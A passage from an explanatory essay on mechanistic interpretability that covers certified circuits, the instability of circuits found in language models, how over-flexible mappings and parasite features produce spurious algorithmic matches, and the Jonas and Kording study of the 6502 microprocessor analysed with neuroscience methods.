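Hadad and colleagues address the same problem by making the test for a circuit much harder to pass. Most methods check a circuit on a sample of inputs, with the rest of the network set to zero or to its average values. Hadad and colleagues use verification software, which can prove a statement about a continuous range of inputs, to certify that the circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a neighbourhood of the original inputs. They also certify that it stays close whatever values the left-out parts take, within the range that some set of inputs produces.

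On images of handwritten digits, circuits found by sampling averaged 12.6 units, and only 19.2% of them were faithful across the whole neighbourhood. The certified circuits were all faithful and not much larger, averaging 15.8 units, but each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for a sampled circuit. On the other image tasks, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampled circuits were faithful across the whole neighbourhood. Many circuits that look like rival explanations on a sample therefore fail a stricter test. This lends some support to the suspicion that lenient criteria inflate the counts. The method works only for fairly small networks so far, because verification is slow.

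The stricter test also changes the verdict on the toy example. Suppose the analyst may set each left-out part to a value from a different input. If only v₁ is in the circuit, setting v₂ to 1 and v₃ to 0 with the others at 0 gives the wrong output. The same goes for every circuit that leaves out any of the first five parts. The smallest circuit that passes is v₁ to v₅, which was not even subset-minimal before, because v₁ alone was enough. (Hadad and colleagues prove, under a condition that permits this kind of mixing, that adding parts to a faithful circuit never breaks it, and that a simple search which removes parts one by one then ends in a subset-minimal circuit.)

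A network can have more than one certified circuit. Suppose a network makes three copies of its input and outputs the majority value. Any two copies determine the output regardless of the third, so there are three certified circuits of the same smallest size. Showing that all three copies matter requires forcing two of them to opposite values, so that the third determines the output.

### Instability in language models

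Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from data, like the result of an opinion poll. A typical method scores each connection by how much the output changes when the connection carries a value from an altered input. It then averages the scores over a dataset and keeps the connections with the highest averages. The scores varied a good deal from one input to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an exactly calculated score was often about half its mean, and with a common fast approximation it often exceeded the mean.

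The circuits varied too. Méloux and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in either. When they redrew the dataset at random from the original examples, the average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they generated new examples of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8 under random redrawing, with at least 100 repeats.

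Changing the settings of the method had a larger effect. One task asks the model to complete a range of years with a later year. Six of the seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 20% of examples, yet the overlap between these circuits and the most typical one ranged from 1 down to 0.086. As with XOR, different circuits performed equally well, but a circuit that disagrees with the model on a fifth of examples is a much weaker explanation than any of the 85 perfect ones. On another task, the circuits disagreed with the same model on at least 69% of examples. Méloux and colleagues note that non-identifiability would persist with unlimited data, whereas some of the instability they measured may come from small samples and rough approximations.

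Other work gives mixed evidence on whether the different circuits found in language models are real alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has parallel pathways that write the same answer simultaneously, so several circuits may each describe something real. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) started from the premise that explanations need not be unique, but found that its own differing circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in models from three families, and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A model may therefore have a nearly unique circuit for one question and many for another. The enumeration on toy networks could not have shown this dependence on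 confidence if it counted only whether an answer was right.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept the non-identifiability result and ask an easier question: whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they hand-coded six methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10, and made 100 variants of each. Four methods used sorting and two used counting. Their measure, which compares the networks' internal values and runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Researchers could use such a measure to group many of the explanations in a long list into families. They could not use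 it to determine which of two inequivalent interpretations of a single network is correct, because a network that fits both counts as implementing both.

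## How much freedom the mapping may have

An analyst who compares a system with an algorithm has to decide which redescriptions of the system to allow. Allowing too few may mean missing an algorithm that the system carries out in an unfamiliar form, while allowing too many may match the system to algorithms that seem unrelated to it. The four-input circuit is small enough to show by hand how easily such unrelated matches arise.

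### Turning one pairing into another

The circuit compares input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4. Its gates have the same outputs on some inputs that the rival pairing, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, treats differently. This rules out the rival if the analyst looks only at the gates' outputs, but Geiger and colleagues let a translation use all of a model's variables, including the inputs.

Let B₁ be the comparison of inputs 1 and 2, and B₂ the comparison of inputs 3 and 4. Suppose the analyst flips both whenever inputs 2 and 3 differ. In arithmetic modulo 2, this means adding a₂ + a₃ to each:

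- B₁ + a₂ + a₃ = (1 + a₁ + a₂) + a₂ + a₃ = 1 + a₁ + a₃
- B₂ + a₂ + a₃ = (1 + a₃ + a₄) + a₂ + a₃ = 1 + a₂ + a₄

The results are the rival's two comparisons, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The output rule stays the same, because flipping both bits never changes whether they match. Flipping them again restores the original values, so the redescription loses no information.

| Inputs | Do 2 and 3 differ? | B₁, B₂ in the circuit | After the flip |
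|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | No | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1100 | Yes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1010 | Yes | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1001 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0100 | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The rival also matches the actual circuit under interventions. On 0100, the rival's comparisons are 1 and 0, so its output is 0. Forcing its first comparison to 0 makes the two agree, and the output becomes 1. To reproduce this in the actual circuit, the analyst forces B₁ to the opposite value, 1, because inputs 2 and 3 differ. B₂ is already 1, so the output also becomes 1. The same method works for every input and for both comparisons. Flipping the values whenever inputs 2 and 4 differ gives the remaining pairing, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. So if analysts may use any translation, a circuit that implements one of the three pairings implements all of them.

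The obvious objection is that the analyst is doing part of the computation. No part of the circuit compares inputs 2 and 3, but the analyst has to compare them to know whether to flip. One way to prevent this is to require the new variables at each stage to depend only on the parts at that stage. The two gates' outputs do not reveal whether inputs 2 and 3 differ, so this rule excludes the flip. But the rule would allow the flip if two extra wires carried copies of inputs 2 and 3 alongside the gates' outputs, even if those wires led nowhere. In many neural networks, every layer retains this kind of information about the input.

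### A theorem about any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues keep the rule that a map must work layer by layer, and prove that it is not enough. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of pieces of text and of digital images.
2. Two different inputs always leave a layer in different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
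3. For every possible answer, each layer has some state that makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has at least one unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and a spare unit in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these conditions, the network implements every algorithm for the task, as judged by interchange interventions. The four-input circuit fails the second assumption because its sixteen inputs produce only four pairs of gate outputs. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly meets it, and they never saw two inputs produce the same state in the small networks they trained. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

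The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. A layer visits no more states than someone could list, and a number line has room for far more points than that. So every state can have its own code number on each of the new coordinates.
2. A code identifies the run that produced it, because no layer has lost information. A rule can therefore look up the value that the algorithm's variable has on that run. Each variable gets one coordinate.
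3. An interchange intervention creates a combination of codes from different runs. For each combination, the algorithm determines what the answer should be.
4. By the third assumption, a whole region of the layer's states leads to that answer. The proof picks an unused state from the region and lets the combination stand for it.

Suppose a network really compares input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4, and an analyst wants to show that it uses the rival pairing. The base is 1110 and the source is 0100. The analyst takes the coordinate for "1 and 3 match" from the source and the others from the base. Inputs 1 and 3 match on 0100, while inputs 2 and 4 differ on 1110, so the rival algorithm gives a no. The analyst then chooses a state that makes the network answer no and assigns the combination to it. The network duly answers no, but only because the analyst worked out the answer beforehand. (Transferring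 the network's real comparison of inputs 1 and 2 would have given a yes.)

A map of this kind is a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues liken it to extreme overfitting. If analysts may use such maps, any network that computes the same function as an algorithm and is big enough counts as implementing it. This is close to Putnam's conclusion about the rock, but harder to dismiss, because the map also gives the right results under interventions that mix values from different runs.

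### What a flexible map can learn

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. To see whether one could be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with three kinds of map. The simplest left the network's units as they are, the second was the usual linear map, and the most flexible was a small neural network in which every step is reversible.

In the larger version of the four-input problem, where each of the four objects is a list of four numbers, the choice of map affected where the comparisons appeared to be in a trained network. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the algorithm with two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the comparisons are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

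They also tried networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. The most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80%. The theorem does not cover this result because it assumes the network solves the task.

The other task was indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched all four perfectly before training, when their weights were random. The two smallest models matched it less well after training than before.

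The map had enough capacity to learn the task from the information that a random network happens to preserve, so a perfect score with such a map is weak evidence about a trained model.

For the task with four objects, Sutter and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that copies the first object into an internal variable and works out the answer from there. All three kinds of map scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although further tests suggested that the network's states contained the first object. The researchers attribute the low scores to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

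In another test, they trained a map on one set of names and evaluated it on different names. The IIA was low, so the map had probably memorised something about the training names. This suggests that testing on new cases can expose some bad maps. But in the main experiments, maps worked on inputs outside the training data, even when the networks were random, so success on new inputs of the same kind does not show that the network itself was performing the computation.

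### Restricting maps to linear ones

Most researchers avoid these problems by allowing only linear maps, usually rotations. A rotation cannot give neighbouring states unrelated codes, so it cannot act as the lookup table in the proof. It also cannot perform the conditional flip that changes one pairing into another. The flip adds 1 to a bit in some cases and subtracts 1 in others, whereas a linear map has to treat a change in the bit the same way whatever the other values are. (This holds for ordinary numbers. In arithmetic modulo 2, the flip is simple addition and therefore linear, so the restriction depends on treating a unit's values as ordinary numbers.)

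The usual justification is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store each variable along its own direction or set of directions in the space of a layer's values. The 410-million-parameter model offers some support. Its accuracy on the names task began to rise at about training step 3,000. The linear map's IIA followed a similar course, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify the inference formally. They also note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map may have learned part of the task too.

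Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store sequences in non-linear representations. A linear map that gives the variable two dimensions can pick out the plane in which the circle lies, so the circle is not a clear counterexample. The recurrent networks are a more serious problem, because an analyst limited to linear maps may miss a variable whose encoding is truly non-linear and wrongly conclude that the network does not use it.

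So a low score with linear maps is ambiguous. Two further lines of work suggest that a high score can also mislead.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and three colleagues (2024) raised one such concern in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. Its input x is either −1 or 1, and

u = x, v = 0, w = x, and the output is y = 2v + w.

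In ordinary runs, all the information about x reaches the output through w. The unit u contains x but has no effect on the output. The unit v could affect the output but is always 0.

Now suppose an analyst tests the direction halfway between u and v. The base has x = −1 and the source has x = 1. Transferring the source's position along this direction raises both u and v by 1:

| | u | v | w | y |
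|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after the transfer | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output changes to the source's value. The reverse transfer also works, and a transfer between two runs with the same x changes nothing, so the IIA is 100%. An analyst might conclude that the network sends x to the output along this direction, although neither u nor v does that in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues called this an *interpretability illusion*. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Makelov's group objected that the method exploits the network's null space, the directions in which a change doesn't affect the output.

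Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using the null space is not wrong in itself. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply.) For example, suppose a network writes a variable onto u alone, and the next layer reads only the sum u + v. Half of the variable's direction lies along u + v and half along u − v. The second half has no effect, because changing u − v leaves the sum the same. But the network still writes the variable onto u, so transferring u is a reasonable test. Wu and colleagues also argued that the supposed illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating a method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causation.

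Their reply shows that overlap with the null space cannot be the criterion. But the two examples still differ. When the network writes its variable onto u and reads u + v, the sum changes whenever the variable does. In the three-unit network, v never changes until the analyst intervenes. A better criterion is whether the part of a direction that affects the output varies with the feature in ordinary runs.

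### Parasite features

*Parasite features* can arise even without a dormant unit. To introduce them, Sutter, Yao and colleagues use a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a language model, with a value of −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the neuron to that direction and treat the combination as a single variable. Transferring this variable from a sentence about a woman to one about a man can then change "is" to "are", even though the number of an English verb doesn't depend on the subject's gender and the neuron cannot affect anything.

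Real models need no extra neuron, since they may already have a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects for other purposes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature under three conditions:

- One direction separates inputs that have a feature from inputs that lack it.
- Another direction controls the output. Beyond a threshold on one side, the model gives one answer, and beyond the opposite threshold it gives the other.
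- The two directions are different, and the inputs in each group lie close enough together along the separating direction.

The map reads the difference between source and base along the separating direction, multiplies it by some factor, and writes the result onto the controlling direction. Suppose the gender reading is between 0.95 and 1.05 for every feminine subject, and between −1.05 and −0.95 for every masculine one. The number reading is always −3, and the verb is singular below −1 and plural above 1. Changing the verb requires raising the number reading by more than 4. Since the genders differ by at least 1.9, a factor above about 2.1 is enough. Two subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.1, and this must not raise the number reading by 2, so the factor has to be below 20. Any factor between these limits will work. In general, there is a suitable factor if

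(largest number reading + threshold) / (gap between the groups) < (smallest distance from a threshold) / (spread within a group).

A rotation reads and writes along the same directions, so it cannot amplify the difference between the genders in this way and can pass on at most half of it. In the example, half the difference is about 1, and the verb stays singular. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that even rotations can find parasite features if the two groups are far enough apart.

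#### Gender and verb number

To look for parasite features in a real model, they paired sentences with masculine and feminine subjects in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They trained maps to make the verb singular when the source sentence had a masculine subject and plural when it had a feminine one. Rotations had some effect, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions had a stronger one.

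They then moved the model's state to points across these two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. One diagonal separated masculine from feminine subjects and the other separated singular from plural verbs, which is the pattern two unrelated directions would produce. When they trained a map on the real rule, that the subject's number determines the verb's number, each group of sentences fell inside the region for its own verb form.

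The proposed rule already fails in ordinary runs, which makes the example less threatening than it first appears. The model produces a singular verb after "the woman", but the rule requires a plural one. Anyone who compared the model's normal outputs with the algorithm's would reject the rule before intervening. Sutter, Yao and colleagues themselves call it benign, since no researcher would propose it.

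#### The carry digit

When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they add 7 and 4 to get 11, then carry a 1 into the tens column. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, proposes that a language model might have an internal variable for this carry. If it does, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

The language model Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers correctly over 99% of the time, so its ordinary outputs fit the algorithm. Rotations failed to find the carry. The slightly more flexible maps from the gender experiment could produce the expected changes, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues give two reasons to think these maps found a parasite feature.

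They first removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found:

| Model | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.1% |
| Without the subspace found by the map | 98.8% |
| Without a random two-dimensional subspace, average of ten trials | 99.12% (± 0.13) |

If the model needed this subspace for the carry, removing it should have caused many more errors. Sutter, Yao and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy does not prove that the model never uses the subspace. The drop was also larger than the variation among the random subspaces would suggest, so the subspace may play a minor role.

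I find their other test more convincing. They trained the same kind of map to make the carry add or subtract a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every choice worked at least 96.6% of the time. There is no reason for a model to add 3 to an answer because of a carry. If the method can find a variable that does this just as easily, its success with 10 is weak evidence about how the model adds. The model may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

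If a benchmark's reference description lists the carry as the variable to find, a method that finds a parasite feature will get a high score for a mechanism the model may not use.

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not define independence formally. They suggest that two directions are independent if their features are unrelated in the training data, or if moving along one does not affect how the other controls the output. Grammar makes clear that a subject's gender should not determine a verb's number. But the carry does affect the tens digit, so researchers have to rely on the pattern of outputs and on further experiments to judge independence there.

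### Other ways to restrict the map

If linear maps can produce spurious matches and non-linear maps can match almost anything, analysts need some other restriction, or a further one.

#### Naturalness

A philosopher might require the variables to be *natural* in David Lewis's sense, so that they group things by real resemblances. That requirement would exclude both Putnam's mapping of the rock, which collects scattered states under one label, and the lookup table in the theorem.

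Naturalness is a less clear guide to choosing between the two pairings, because each sounds artificial when described in terms of the other. For example, an analyst who starts from the original comparisons has to describe one of the rival's as "B₁, but flipped when inputs 2 and 3 differ". In a chip, the wires can settle the choice, because one wire carries the result of comparing inputs 1 and 2. The obvious counterparts in a neural network are its units, but networks often spread variables over many units. Deciding which directions are natural then requires a theory of how networks store information, which is what researchers were hoping to learn.

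#### Independent grounds for content

Analysts could also require each internal state to represent the right thing before they look for an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for mappings may lead to too many claims about what a system represents. To avoid circularity, analysts would have to determine what each state represents without relying on the algorithm.

The simplest account of content, that a state represents whatever it carries information about, does not help. Under the theorem's second assumption, every layer carries complete information about the input. The extra neuron in the thought experiment carries perfect information about gender but has no effect on the rest of the model. An account of content would therefore have to consider how the system uses a state as well as what produces it, which means studying causal roles again.

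#### Penalties for complexity

A complexity penalty would make an analyst prefer a simple map unless a more complicated one scored much better. Sutter and colleagues compare this with an older debate about *probes*, small models trained to predict some property of an input from a network's internal values. A powerful probe may itself learn to calculate the property. Researchers therefore measured how much a probe could memorise, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, or counted the information needed to describe it. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these methods settled the debate.

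Some evidence suggests that a map's complexity is informative. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match on the names task. But no one has a principled way to decide how many percentage points of IIA justify an extra layer in the map. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and recommend choosing case by case.

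Requiring the map to be simple also does little to rule out spurious maps. The flip that changes one pairing into another only requires comparing two inputs. The map under which the spurious carry appeared was a rotation with an adjustment to two dimensions. A complexity penalty strict enough to exclude these maps might exclude many legitimate ones too.

#### States that occur in normal running

As a last restriction, an analyst could accept a result only if the state that the intervention produces also occurs in some ordinary run. The hand-built network that compares two pairs passes this test. Transferring the first comparison from 1000 into 1110 leaves the first row of hidden units in exactly the state that the input 1010 produces.

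The lookup table fails because the proof sends new combinations to states that no ordinary run visits. The interpretability illusion also fails, since v is never 1 in an ordinary run. But the test would be too strict for most trained networks. If every input leaves a layer in a unique state, changing only one variable will usually produce a state that has never occurred. Researchers would have to accept states that are close enough to familiar ones, and decide how to measure closeness. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* treats some unfamiliar states as harmless and others as misleading.

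Parasite features can pass even a strict version of the test. In the example with gender and number readings, a transfer from "the woman" to "the man" produces a feminine gender reading and a plural number reading. The input "the women" might well put the model in that same state. Sutter, Yao and colleagues make the general point that the changed state may be one the model reaches naturally from different inputs.

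Controls seem more useful to me than any single restriction on the map. A researcher who wants to claim that a model has a carry variable can train the same kind of map on a network with random weights, and on rules the model could not plausibly follow, such as adding 3 after a carry. If those maps score as well as the one for the real carry, the score is not evidence for the claim, whether or not the map is linear.

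## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

An interchange intervention starts from a proposed algorithm, but neuroscientists who study a brain region usually don't have one. They record activity, damage parts and look for patterns, hoping to find the mechanism. Jonas and Kording tried this approach on a computer chip that engineers already understood.

Brown (2014) had already imagined such an experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, selects the few that cannot display video properly, and finds that they share damage to the video card. She has shown that the card is necessary for video, but Brown doubts that she understands how the computer works.

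### Three games as behaviours

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from several 6502s with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through a microscope. From 72 images, software and human annotators traced 3,510 transistors that act as switches, along with their connections. The images did not capture one layer of the chip, so the group had to infer 1,018 more transistors from the rest of the circuit. Each of these holds a line at a high voltage until a switch pulls it low. This unusually complete record is therefore still partly inferred, but the simulated chip can run the original games, which suggests that the inference was sound.

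Jonas and Kording treated three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. Each "behaviour" was a game starting up by itself, simulated for ten seconds. Nobody played the games in the simulation, which had no joystick and ran at about a thousand clock cycles a second, compared with about a million on the real chip.

### What the analyses returned

The first analysis used only the chip's wiring. Jonas and Kording had developed a statistical method for connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. It groups parts that connect to other groups in similar ways and at similar distances. They applied it to the area around three of the chip's registers, which store one byte each. One group contained transistors that hold a digital value in time with the clock. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low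 one and vice versa. Another group controlled when the registers put data on a shared line or took data from it.

Their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), had presented the same result as a success because the groups were "recognizable to computer architects". In 2017 they called it "superficially impressive" and thought it left them nowhere near understanding the processor. They were now comparing the same grouping with a different description of the chip. In 2014 they had used a list of the roles that transistors play, which the groups matched well. In 2017 they used an account of how the chip processes information, and a correct list of roles is only a small part of that.

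Next, they lesioned the chip one transistor at a time. They forced the transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games drew a frame | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist who found a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording knew this would be wrong, because the chip's transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that any program may use.

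Almost 45% of the transistors (1,565) could each be stuck on without stopping any game from starting. This is compatible with Coward's claim that a single connection error in a computing system will cause a malfunction, because a fault might appear only after the first frame, or only in an instruction that none of the games had used by then. A transistor might also be harmless when stuck on but not when stuck off.

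*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, a later paper that discusses this experiment, argues that damaging one part at a time has deeper problems. Local damage can change activity throughout a network, even in places with no direct connection to the damaged part, so a lesion's effect may not show what that part itself contributes. Damaging every part in turn does not solve this, and it does not reveal backups either. In the network with copies A and B, neither lesion alone changes the output, so both units look irrelevant.

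Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's tuning, which is how strongly it responds to some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared a transistor's recent spikes with the brightness of the last pixel that Space Invaders had drawn. A few transistors were clearly tuned to a particular brightness. The paper shows five tuned transistors, and Jonas and Kording knew that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If a transistor switches on more often in a stage when the screen is brighter, its activity and the brightness will be correlated even though neither controls the other.

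**Correlations.** They then recorded which of 64 transistors switched at the same moment. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Researchers have found the same combination in neurons and often hope to learn something from it about how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

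Brain scans and many electrode recordings measure the combined activity of large numbers of neurons. To imitate them, Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching within several regions of the chip. Different regions had different rhythms, and the activity was spread across frequencies in roughly the way that some neuroscientists take as a sign of a brain poised between order and disorder. The rhythms were real by-products of the computation, but they gave little information about how information moved through the chip.

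The regional averages were also used to test for Granger causality, which counts one signal as influencing another if adding the first signal's past to the second's improves the prediction of the second's future. The regions contained two parts of the decoder (which turns an instruction into control signals), the status bits, the registers and the accumulator (the register that receives the results of arithmetic).

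| Inference | Jonas and Kording's verdict |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | True |
| The registers influence the accumulator | True |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | Misleading, since they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong, since it obviously does |

The third inference may have arisen because both parts of the decoder respond to the same instruction. If one part switches slightly earlier, its activity will help predict the other part's activity without affecting it. The fourth inference may be true of Pitfall's start-up, though not of the chip in general. The 6502 has instructions that copy the accumulator into other registers, but the game might hardly use them during the tenth of a second that the analysis covered.

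Jonas and Kording also made the test of Granger causality easier by placing each recording site within a known functional block of the chip. Because they supplied the blocks themselves, the analysis could not have recovered them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), an essay that applies the study to AI, nevertheless criticizes Granger causality for not recovering them.

**Components.** Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors together, using a technique that approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. They set the number of patterns to six by hand because that gave the most interpretable result, then compared each pattern with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the processor's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing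 to it.

This analysis is arguably the most successful of the set, since the clock and the read-write signal are both important to the processor. But the match does not show what the chip does between clock ticks. It also depended on the list of 25 named signals. Without the names, a researcher would have found a regular pulse and still had to work out what it was for.

### The engineers' description

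The description that the methods failed to reach appears in slides for a talk on the study, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, under the heading "How it actually works". It has several levels:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Cycle | Fetch an instruction from memory, decode it and carry it out |
| Modules | Instruction fetcher, decoder, registers, arithmetic logic unit |
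| Arithmetic | Adders for single binary digits, joined to add whole bytes |
| Gates | AND, OR, XOR and others, each with a truth table |
| Transistors | Switches with three terminals |
| Silicon | The shape and position of each transistor |

A one-bit adder shows how the levels fit together. It takes two digits, A and B, and a carry from the column to the right, and calculates

sum = A XOR B XOR carry-in

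carry-out = (A AND B) OR (carry-in AND (A XOR B)).

If all three inputs are 1, the sum and carry are both 1, which together make binary 11, or three. An engineer can describe this at a higher level as one column of an addition, or at lower levels as a handful of gates and then as transistors.

Commentators accepted this description as the standard without much argument. Faculty of Language's *Testing our tools* (2016) called it "what we know to be the correct answer". In an announcement by the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, Jonas justified it by pointing out that humans had designed the processor from the transistors up to the software.

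The fact that the chip was designed is a good reason to trust the description, but not a sufficient one, because a design can contain mistakes. The description's usefulness is another reason to trust it. Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could repair a broken device, and a repairer can use this description to work out which module to suspect when additions come out wrong. Engineers can use it to replace the adder with a faster one without changing the decoder. They can also predict how the chip will handle a program not yet written, so the description meets the standard for explanation that Geiger and colleagues set.

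Coward gives a reason to think the modules exist in the wiring and not just in textbooks. Designers want different features to share components, because separate components for each feature would cost too much. They also want to change one feature without disturbing the rest, to find and replace damaged parts, and to manufacture the system with few errors. He argues that these demands conflict, and that balancing them forces designers to organise a complex system into modules within modules.

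If the modules are in the wiring, a suitable method should be able to find some of them, and there is evidence that one can. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes a tool that analyses a netlist, a list of components and connections like the one for the 6502. It looks for carry chains, the rows of elements that pass a carry from one digit to the next. The tool found the arithmetic logic unit in a simple 8-bit microprocessor. In two other processors it misplaced the module's boundaries and recognised few operations, but it identified the unit's function when given the correct boundary. Across all the circuits with carry chains, it matched only 29% of the modules it built from those chains to known operations.

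The tool did better than the neuroscientific methods because its designers knew what an adder looks like. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders too if they had known that the processor had them. So the wiring was enough to find at least part of the engineers' hierarchy, but only for someone who already knew what an adder is.

#### Other true descriptions of the chip

The engineers' description of the chip is incomplete. Each 6502 instruction begins with a byte that specifies the operation, and the manufacturer documented only 151 of the 256 possible bytes. The other 105 also have effects, because the decoder responds to every byte in some way. One loads the same value into two registers at once, and some programmers used such instructions. Anyone can work out their effects from the wiring. A method that discovered an undocumented instruction would be right about the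 chip but would not match the reference description.

The adder also has more than one reading. Take the bytes 11111110 and 00000101:

| | First byte | Second byte | Result 00000011, with a carry of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 0 to 255 | 254 | 5 | 259, since the carry stands for 256 |
| Numbers from −128 to 127 | −2 | 5 | 3, ignoring the carry |

The chip follows the same steps in both rows. It sets one status bit that is useful for the first reading and another for the second, and which one gets checked depends on the program. A person with the complete record of transistors can tell that both readings are available, but not which one a game uses when it calculates a barrel's position.

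Even the regional averages were accurate. Coward notes that treating all transistors as more or less identical is hopeless for explaining a computer's features but appropriate for overall characteristics such as heat flow and electrical noise. An engineer designing a cooling system would have little use for a description of the fetch-and-decode cycle. Jonas and Kording judged the methods against a description of how a processor computes, and their verdict that the methods failed applies to that question.

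### The processor and the game it runs

Each of the three games was sold on a cartridge and is stored in the cartridge's memory chip, not in the processor's 3,510 transistors. The chip holds 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, and the processor reads its instructions from it. Pacific Standard's *In Search of Donkey Kong* describes the researchers plugging cartridges into a virtual console. Swapping the cartridge changes the game on the screen but leaves every transistor in the processor, and every connection between them, the same.

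The question "What is it computing?" therefore has two answers. The processor fetches and carries out whatever instructions it receives, and when it runs Donkey Kong, it calculates where the barrels are and whether one has hit the player. The transistor record supports the first answer, but the second also requires the contents of the cartridge, the values in memory when the game starts, and any moves the player makes. Working out the picture from these calculations requires the wiring of the graphics chip as well, which Visual6502 had also reconstructed.

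*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* describes a later and very different use of the same kind of processor. The device is built from an Apple IIe, which contains a 6502, and handles sensitive radiation measurements during inspections. Inspectors have to trust both the hardware and the software, and the designers valued the Apple IIe partly because both are well documented. An inspector could not determine from a perfect record of the processor alone whether the machine was checking a warhead or running the video game Pitfall.

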